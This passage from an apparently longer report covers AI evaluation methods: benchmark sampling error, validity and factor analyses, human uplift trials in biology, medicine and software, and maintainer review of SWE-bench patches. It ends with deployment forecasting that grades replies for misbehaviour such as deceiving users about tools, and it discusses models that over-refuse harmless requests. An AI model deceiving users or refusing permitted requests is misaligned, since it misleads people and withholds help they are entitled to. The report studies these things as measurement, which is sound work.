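Each score in such a comparison has some sampling error. If a model answers 80 per cent of 200 independent items correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/200}$, or about 2.8 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval extends about 5.5 points either way. If the items come in groups of five, with each group about a single passage, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 items give about as much information as 91 independent ones. The interval then extends about 8 points either way.

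This is a problem for any acceptance criterion based on a small difference in scores. Suppose a firm will replace its model with a new one that scores at least 2 points higher on the same 200 items. If the two models are equally good, but on 20 per cent of items one succeeds and the other fails, the new model has about a 29 per cent chance of meeting the criterion by luck. The observed difference would have to be about 6 points for its 95 per cent confidence interval to exclude zero. To reduce the margin of error on the difference to 2 points, the firm would need about 1,900 items.

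A fixed pass mark has the same weakness. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from AISI, describes a hypothetical rule that treats a dangerous capability as a concern above 25 per cent correct. The paper argues that it makes little sense to call 24.9 per cent harmless and 25.1 per cent risky. Even with 1,000 items, the margin of error at that level is about 2.7 points. The paper recommends criteria based on probability, which could mean acting once there is, say, a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is above the threshold.

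The scores of the best models often differ by less than the margin of error. Amin (2026) found in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that the top five scores on SWE-bench Verified, most of them reported by the models' developers, were within 1.3 points of one another, or six or seven of its 500 tasks. A single score near 80 per cent on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Evaluators can compare two models more precisely if the models tend to solve the same tasks, but they need each model's result on every task.

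### Accuracy on these items and on others like them

How much sampling error matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed items in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar items.

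A model that always solves 160 of 200 items and never solves the other 40 has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80 per cent, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy still has a margin of error of 5.5 points, because another 200 items might include more or fewer of the kind it fails. Repeating the test would not reduce this margin. If a model instead had an 80 per cent chance of solving each item, ten attempts at each would reduce the margin on both quantities to about 1.8 points.

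Keller and colleagues show how to estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which analyses the results of many AI models together. A simple version is

$$Y_{ijk} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_{ij}), \qquad \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_i + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_u^2).$$

Here $Y_{ijk}$ is 1 if model $i$ solves item $j$ on attempt $k$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that it does. The model's ability is $\beta_i$, and the item's easiness is $u_j$, which varies randomly with variance $\sigma_u^2$. Generalized accuracy is the average of $p_{ij}$ over all items this distribution could produce. For example, a model with $\beta_i = 2$ has an 88 per cent chance of solving an item of average difficulty. If $\sigma_u = 2$, its generalized accuracy is only about 78 per cent, because hard items lower its chances more than easy items raise them.

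Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a generalized linear mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of questions) were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing clearly on the wider population.

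In the same analysis, chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' actual difficulty for the models. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard had the same average score, about 83 per cent, but the variation in their scores came from different sources. On word problems about small tables, models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add questions to the first task and attempts per question to the second.

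Modelling individual results instead of averaging them can make a comparison look much more decisive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, compared the factual correctness of GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewers. The difference had a p-value of 0.046 when the analysis used averages for each paper, and below 0.001 when it used a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) of the individual results.

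The extra precision depends on assumptions. The simple model above assumes that an easy item is easier for every AI model to the same degree, which is wrong if one model is better at chemistry and another at physics. "Similar items" also needs a definition. For Humanity's Last Exam, similar items would have to be questions that leading models had failed, including those with wrong reference answers.

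### Whether tests of the same construct agree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Seventeen covered four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. They sampled 1,000 items from any benchmark that had more than that.

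They excluded four benchmarks on which the best model was barely ahead of the median one. They excluded another four that ranked three models differently from HELM, an earlier large benchmarking project. The differences apparently came from answer formats. The instructions for one of these benchmarks, bAbI, require a one-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 items need two words. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52. Comparing the order of three models is a rough check, since only six orders are possible, but it found a fault that an item audit should also have caught.

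For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between the model rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked models similarly. Safety benchmarks often did not, and many correlations among tests of bias, refusal or safety detection were close to zero or negative. Two benchmarks labelled as tests of bias can therefore favour quite different models. Neither is necessarily faulty, because "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies.

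A second analysis used the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong results for each item. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted two statistical models, one that gave each AI model a single ability and one that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both to predict a fifth of the results, which they had held back. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the predictions rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. If separate abilities improve the predictions a lot, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

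| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fail the discriminant test, because using separate abilities improves the statistical model no more for a mixed pair than for two reasoning benchmarks. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks seem to pass easily, but part of their large gain may come from a single tendency, general caution. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, which raises their scores on refusal benchmarks and lowers their scores on over-refusal benchmarks. The single-ability model can't represent this inverse relationship.

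Similar rankings can also come from similar test methods. In bias benchmarks, gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed more closely than gender scores from different benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and found that a shared score format predicted similar rankings more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). When they classified format only by whether an AI judge graded the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept disappeared.

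This last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all the refusal benchmarks use an AI judge and the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks don't, so an apparent effect of format could instead reflect the difference between refusal and capability. The main exception, a multiple-choice refusal test called SGBench-mcq, does group with the other multiple-choice tests. Grading the same refusal items in both formats would give stronger evidence.

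The method is more convincing when researchers also examine the individual items. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ item, a woman and a man often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify which of them is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A biased model might choose the man, but so might an unbiased one that reasons badly. BBQ scores could therefore rise because models reason better, even if they are no less biased.

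Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024. But they had to leave out multi-turn and human-graded benchmarks, and they chose the labels for the groups themselves. Their correlations also don't control for general capability, which could make scores on almost any two capability tests correlate.

### How many abilities the scores reflect

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, or *factors*, that explain the correlations among many scores. If there is one factor $F$, the standardised score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

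$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j F_i + e_{ij},$$

where the *loading* $\lambda_j$ is the strength of the benchmark's relation to the factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything specific to that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. Amin found a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond across 34 models. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single factor would produce that figure, although one benchmark asks for working code and the other for answers to science questions.

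The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are included. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 on the general factor have a correlation of 0.81. Among frontier models alone, the general factor might have only a quarter of that variance. If the benchmark-specific variance stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.52. Benchmarks that seem interchangeable across models of all sizes can therefore give a buyer different rankings of the few models worth considering.

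Researchers disagree about the number of factors, partly because they use different rules to decide which to keep. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites one study that found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks, and another that found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu's own study, published in August, examines whether *economic benchmarks*, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with tools, measure anything distinct from general capability.

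The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Each row is a model at one reasoning setting, and 96 rows had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the analysis. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line), τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis and reported the ones that failed.

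The structural test used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than almost any factor from random data of the same size. With each benchmark contributing one unit of variance, the first factor accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units, far above the 1.79 needed. The second accounted for 0.91, below the 1.57 needed. Only one factor passed, both before and after Zhu removed the trend associated with release date, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. They clustered when Zhu extracted three factors, but no rule supported keeping three, and the factors were strongly correlated.

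Release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The drop of 14.9 points just missed Zhu's pass mark of 15, but its 95 per cent interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the result is inconclusive. With only one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu sensibly advises buyers to compare models released at around the same time, since a leaderboard of older and newer models mostly reflects general progress.

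The predictive test gave a different result. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, re-estimating the factors without the hidden scores. A simple average explained 77.1 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8 per cent. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, about a sixth, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks but uncertain for τ²-Bench.

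Zhu concludes that anyone who claims validity for a benchmark should say which of the two tests it passed. The tests measure different things, though, so their results don't really conflict. The predictive test shows that a single average leaves out some of the information on the leaderboard. But three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than the average did, by a mean of 0.048, so the test doesn't show that the economic benchmarks contribute that information. Zhu also didn't hide all four economic benchmarks at once, so they could help predict one another. The result held only for linear prediction methods. Methods based on decision trees were less accurate overall and predicted better with the simple average.

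### What a dataset adds to general capability

Suppose that a dataset's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with an outcome that matters, such as how well a model resolves customer complaints. General capability has a correlation of 0.85 with the outcome and 0.90 with the dataset. The *partial correlation* measures how closely the dataset and the outcome are still related after removing what general capability predicts about each:

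$$\frac{0.80 - 0.85 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{(1-0.85^2)(1-0.90^2)}} \approx 0.15.$$

General capability alone explains 72.3 per cent of the variance in the outcome, and adding the dataset raises this only to 72.9 per cent, even though the dataset looked like an excellent predictor. The partial correlation between dataset score and outcome, controlling for general capability, is about 0.15. About 170 independent models would be needed for a 95 per cent interval around that value to exclude zero.

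The partial correlation depends on how well evaluators measure general capability. If their index is noisy, its correlations might fall to 0.80 with the outcome and 0.85 with the dataset. The partial correlation would then be 0.38, even though the dataset hasn't changed. A noisy index therefore makes specialised datasets look more useful than they are.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested incremental validity for commonsense reasoning. They ran 23 openly available models from six families on four benchmarks, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, and on a filtered or paraphrased version of each. They compared the scores with results on eight other tasks, including tests of sarcasm, indirect requests, mistaken beliefs and the physical plausibility of stories. They used tests of grammar, science, and mathematics and logic to control for general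 capability.

Scores on commonsense benchmarks correlated with scores on only a few of the tasks. The clearest positive correlations were with False Beliefs, a task about what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP, a task about physical plausibility. Some correlations were negative, particularly with a task about implied meaning. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed by six places from its rank on another task. Benchmarks didn't reliably predict scores on tasks from their own domain better than scores on other tasks, so a high score on Social IQA is poor evidence of a specifically social skill.

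Gevers and Daelemans found no statistically significant partial correlations after controlling for model size, family and the other test scores. With 23 models and at least seven variables to control for, a partial correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach significance, even before correcting for the number of tests. A dataset with a value of 0.15, the modest figure used in the worked example, would almost certainly go unnoticed.

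They also trained a predictor on five families and tested it on the sixth. With only model size and the control tests, it had an $R^2$ of −0.28 for accuracy on False Beliefs, worse than predicting the average for every model. Adding commonsense scores raised this to 0.48. For TRIP, $R^2$ rose from 0.04 to 0.45. These figures are for the best of several combinations of commonsense scores, so they are probably somewhat too high. Still, they suggest that commonsense benchmarks help predict scores on a few similar tasks.

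The revised benchmarks predicted no better than the originals, so correcting items doesn't necessarily make a dataset a better guide to other tasks. Three of the four ranked the models in almost the same order as before. This fits the audits of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, in which corrections changed the scores much more than the rankings. The fourth revised benchmark, a paraphrased WinoGrande called WinoWhat, did change the ranking, but its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original.

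Some of the comparison tasks were very small. One had 31 items, so a score of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The models included families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OPT, and none was at the frontier. Gevers and Daelemans also scored the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, rather than the written text that users see.

### Related models and shared flaws

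All these designs treat models as independent cases, although many models share training data, methods or an earlier version of the same model. Across 23 independent models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.58 to 0.91. If the models in each of six families behaved almost identically, there would be only six independent cases, and the interval would run from just below zero to 0.98. Desai and colleagues resample whole families to account for this, which makes the intervals better reflect the uncertainty but doesn't increase the number of families. Some models also appear more than once in Zhu's data, which has 96 rows but only 89 distinct models.

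All the datasets may also have the same flaw, and testing more models wouldn't solve that. If some developers train on more of the public web, their models may have seen more items from every public benchmark. Those models would then do better on all of the benchmarks, and scores on different benchmarks would correlate strongly even if they partly measured exposure to the answers.

None of the three studies includes an outcome from real use. Gevers and Daelemans call their eight comparison tasks "downstream", but these are also datasets with fixed answers. Patterns in scores can therefore cast doubt on a claim, as they do for BBQ, but they can't show that a score predicts what happens in use. For example, ten benchmarks might all supply texts that the real product has to find for itself, as in Reynolds's legal example, and still rank the models almost identically, and no analysis of their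 scores would reveal this difference from real use.

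## Controlled experiments with human users

A randomised trial can show whether a system helps the people who use it, which correlations among datasets can't. For example, a model's high score on first aid questions suggests that people who have the model will handle an emergency better than people who don't. Researchers can test this by randomly giving the model to some people and not to others, then counting how many in each group succeed. AI evaluators call such experiments uplift studies, and some of these studies have found that AI made people slower.

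### How a trial tests the inference from a score

Each participant has two possible outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the AI system and $Y(0)$ without it. Researchers can observe only one of them, so they estimate the average effect,

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

from the difference between the two groups. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison. If participants chose for themselves, the group with the AI system might contain more people who were already good at the task. Researchers can also randomise tasks instead of people, so that each person does some tasks with the system and some without it. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but participants may use what they learned from the AI on one task when they do the next.

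The comparison group determines what the result means. The Network defines uplift relative to a "status quo", such as internet access. Suppose 20 per cent of people complete a task with a search engine, 30 per cent with last year's model and 33 per cent with a new one. The new model's uplift is 13 percentage points over the search engine but only 3 over the older model. A developer deciding whether to release the new model may care more about the second figure.

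Researchers should choose the main outcome in advance and have it judged by people who don't know which group a participant was in. They can't hide the assignment from participants, who know whether they are talking to an AI system. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies. Some of them worried that participants' expectations of AI affect the results.

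Most of these trials are small. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 50 to 75 per cent, and would miss most smaller effects. The analysis should count all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who gave up. If the AI system keeps struggling participants from leaving, for example, comparing only those who stayed would make it look less useful than it is.

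### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests.

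The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

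Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would have required roughly 440 people per group, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

The trial is strong evidence that very few novices could complete the sequence with mid-2025 models in the time available, but weak evidence about whether the models helped. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4 per cent of participants would succeed with the models and 18.8 per cent without them. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted 27 per cent with the models and 12 per cent without. If the true rate with the models had been 27 per cent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77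 people would have been about one in a million.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. It estimates that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the true ratio is above 1 is 85.5 per cent. The estimate is more precise partly because the model assumes that AI access has similar effects on different tasks. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with AI access and 55.3 per cent without it (P = 0.059).

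The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a participant who gets stuck at one step also misses the later steps in that task. Still, the pattern suggests that the models helped people get started and make partial progress, which a count of completed sequences would not show.

Hong and colleagues chose models for the trial that had done very well on three sets of biology questions. One set was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The trial included OpenAI's o3, and Götting and colleagues, who built the test, reported in 2025 that o3 scored 43.8 per cent on it. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialties.

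The trial doesn't refute the benchmark, because a score of 43.8 per cent doesn't imply any particular completion rate for novices. Linking the two requires a separate prediction, and the closest available here are the forecasts made before the trial. Both predicted that the models would slightly more than double the completion rate. The forecasts were far too high for both groups, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates still includes a doubling, so the trial can't rule out the relative benefit that people expected.

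### Members of the public with medical questions

A medical trial gives a cleaner comparison because its researchers gave the same cases to the models and to people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read everyday medical scenarios written by doctors, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a comparison group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

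When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the comparison group on either measure.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly seven out of ten conversations. This was less often than when they were given the full scenarios, probably in part because users often left out symptoms. The larger drop in accuracy came afterwards, when users had to decide which of the model's suggestions to believe. A dataset that gives the model all the facts and grades its answer directly would miss both problems.

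Bean, Payne and colleagues also had language models play the patients, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. These simulated conversations did not predict the failures seen with real participants, so evaluators can't yet replace a trial with simulated users. The trial was also partly artificial, since participants acted out a scenario rather than worrying about their own symptoms. People who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to do so.

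### Experienced software developers

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, studied experts. Its *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial with 16 developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

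Before the trial, the developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. User surveys are therefore a poor substitute for measured outcomes, at least for speed.

The result surprised many people because contemporary models did well on programming benchmarks, which measure whether a model can produce code that passes a set of tests. METR studied whether AI saves time for someone who knows a large project, has to check the AI's work and must meet the project's standards for style and documentation. A model that can solve many tasks by itself can still slow such a person down.

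METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Among developers who had taken part before, tasks with AI took an estimated 18 per cent less time, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Among new recruits, they took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, although it had changed from a slowdown to a speedup. The error seems to come from misreading METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", which refers to a fall in the time taken.

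METR regards the new data as "very weak evidence" of how much AI now helps, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without it, and others held back tasks they wanted to do with AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will find no effect. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen the tasks. The problem will probably get worse as people come to depend on AI, so trials with an AI-free comparison group may become hardest to run where AI is most useful.

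### Why a trial and a dataset can disagree

One possible reason is that the dataset leaves out part of what the work requires. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Written questions also can't test manual skill. If these are the main problems, the benchmark can still measure a model's knowledge well, but it doesn't support claims about novices in a laboratory.

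Alternatively, the users may not have used the model well. In the biology trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI models never uploaded an image, although some of the models could have helped them interpret one. Heavier use did not predict success in growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of AI use and results. This evidence is weak because the amount of use was not randomised. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

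Uplift also depends on the interface. Both groups in the biology trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone do a physical task may teach more than reading instructions, even correct ones. A system that watched users through a camera and corrected them might give much more uplift with the same model and benchmark score.

Low statistical power can also make a trial appear to contradict a dataset when it doesn't. This is a serious possibility for the biology trial's main outcome but not for the medical trial, which had 1,298 people and would be unlikely to miss a benefit close to the size expected from the models' own result of 94.9 per cent.

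Researchers could separate some of these explanations by randomising more than access to AI. For example, they could give half of the AI group a week of training instead of a few hours, and half of each subgroup a different interface. If training closed the gap, the users' lack of skill was the problem. But each comparison would then involve fewer people, which is a problem for a trial with only nine successes in total.

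A null result on one path to misuse also doesn't rule out uplift on others, as an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned. Another limitation is that researchers can't recruit real attackers and have to use students or professionals, whose motives are different.

The models in a trial are usually out of date by the time it is published. GPT-5 came out while Hong and colleagues were still running their trial, and they published six months after the last session. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in a day, but a new trial needs new participants. Users also change, so even a trial of the same model might give a different result a year later. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguish how well people do with a model today from how well they will do after several years of practice. Trials usually measure current performance, although decisions about releasing a model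 often depend on how well people will do with that practice.

### Proposals for standardising trials

On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published draft US government guidance for these experiments, Special Publication 2400-801, and asked for comments by 22 February. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" to mean super intelligence. The draft is the first step towards agreed practice in this area, which the Network's guide leaves out.

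RAND, a US research institute, had published suggestions in an earlier edition of the interview study, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in March 2026. The interviewees wanted shared libraries of tasks, so that each research team wouldn't have to invent its own. They also wanted agreed methods for choosing comparison groups, measures of participants' skill with AI, and access to model versions that stay unchanged throughout a study. The biology trial, which shares two authors with the interview study, shows how far a well-funded team could follow some of this advice.

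| Suggestion | What happened in the biology trial |
|---|---|
| State exactly what the comparison group can use | Internet access, with known AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search results |
| Reduce differences in skill with AI | Four hours of training for everyone before assignment |
| Keep the groups apart and prevent cheating | Separate rooms, study laptops and blocked websites; 4 of 76 people in the comparison group reported occasional use of AI |
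| Keep the model version fixed | Not done: participants got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35 |

Adding new models partway through made the trial more realistic, because a real novice would also have switched to them. The comparison between the groups is still fair, since everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time. But the result describes a changing mixture of models, so researchers can't match it to one model's benchmark score. To test a dataset, they need a trial that uses the same model throughout.

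Developers would have to cooperate, because only they can guarantee that a model won't change during a study. One interviewee said that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was preparing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Another suggested using staggered product releases as natural experiments. Companies often give a product to some customers before others, and comparing the two groups would cost little. The comparison is valid only if the company doesn't choose the early customers for reasons that also affect the outcome.

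The suggestions come from a small and uneven sample. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16, of whom 14 worked at US institutions and only one at an AI company. The interviewees based most of their suggestions on experience, and nobody has compared trials that adopt these suggestions with trials that don't.

### Using a trial to calibrate a dataset

If trials are too slow to keep up with new models, evaluators could use a few of them to learn how scores relate to uplift, then use the dataset alone for later models. (Calibration in this sense means relating scores to an outcome, rather than checking stated probabilities.) The simplest version is a straight line:

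$$\text{uplift} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{score}.$$

A trial of one model gives a single data point, which is not enough to estimate a slope. The biology trial also gives at most one, because participants could switch freely among several models. The medical trial tested three models separately, but none gave users an advantage over the comparison group, so it offers little basis for an estimate.

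Even two good trials wouldn't be enough to usefully predict a new model's effect. Suppose a model that scores 40 per cent on the dataset raises people's success rate from 20 to 25 per cent, and a model that scores 60 per cent raises it from 20 to 30. A straight line through these results gives a predicted uplift of 15 points for a new model that scores 80 per cent. But with 200 people in each group of each trial, the 95 per cent margin of error on that prediction is about 19 points. The results would be consistent with the new model slightly lowering people's success rate or raising it above 50 per cent, even if the relationship really is a straight line.

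Uplift may not rise steadily with scores on the dataset. It could stay near zero until a model is reliable enough for a novice to trust, and then rise quickly. The dataset could also saturate, so that later models all score close to 100 per cent while the help they give continues to grow. In both cases, safety decisions based on the calibrated dataset would dangerously underestimate the risk from the most capable models.

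Calibration also assumes that everything outside the model stays the same, including users' skill, the interface, and the comparison group's resources. A score must also mean the same thing for old and new models, which it won't if the new ones have trained on the items. Evaluators can monitor some of these conditions, but they can't tell from a 2025 calibration alone whether users in 2027 write better prompts.

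It is more defensible for evaluators to apply the calibration only to models whose scores fall within the range already tested, for similar users and tools, and to run another trial when a model scores above that range. They could also make the dataset more like the trial by basing items on real novices' messages, with their missing details and mistaken assumptions. These items would test whether a model asks for the facts it needs. Evaluators could then show the model's replies to a fresh group of novices, who would choose what to do next. This would cost much less than eight weeks in a laboratory, and it would cover the step at which users in the medical trial lost most of the benefit of the models' medical knowledge.

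## Comparisons with real work and deployed systems

Randomised trials are slow and expensive, so much of the evidence about how AI systems perform in practice comes from studies without random assignment. Researchers can ask the people who would receive a system's work whether they would accept it, compare forecasts made for a new model with records of its use, or give a system one long task in the real world and observe what it does. These studies are closer to real use than a dataset is, but without a randomised comparison group it is harder to tell what caused a result.

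### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's patch (its proposed change to the code) by tests alone, but in a real project a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked in GitHub as usual, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

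METR also resubmitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 68 per cent, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test pass rate. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58 per cent of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment.

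The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, so the 95 per cent interval around 68 per cent runs from about 55 to 81. METR doesn't include this uncertainty in its results. Replacing 68 with either end of the interval would put the average gap at about 16 or 30 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. A human could quickly fix the first kind of problem, so METR tried a more lenient rule that counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores under this rule were still about half their test scores.

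Model rankings may also depend on whether success is judged by tests or by maintainers. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 39 minutes based on the tests, second of the five models, but 2 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, joint last. METR considers these estimates unstable, but it also found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. A buyer who cares about maintainable code might therefore choose the wrong model by relying on the benchmark.

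The maintainers reviewed solutions to the benchmark's tasks, so the study checks the benchmark's grading but not whether its tasks represent a programmer's work. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, the tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 issues, although OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests are more common. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

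Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so the result does not show the most these agents could do. METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant among only those models that were the best available at their release.

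### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use OpenAI's records of what people actually ask ChatGPT to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to test the forecast.

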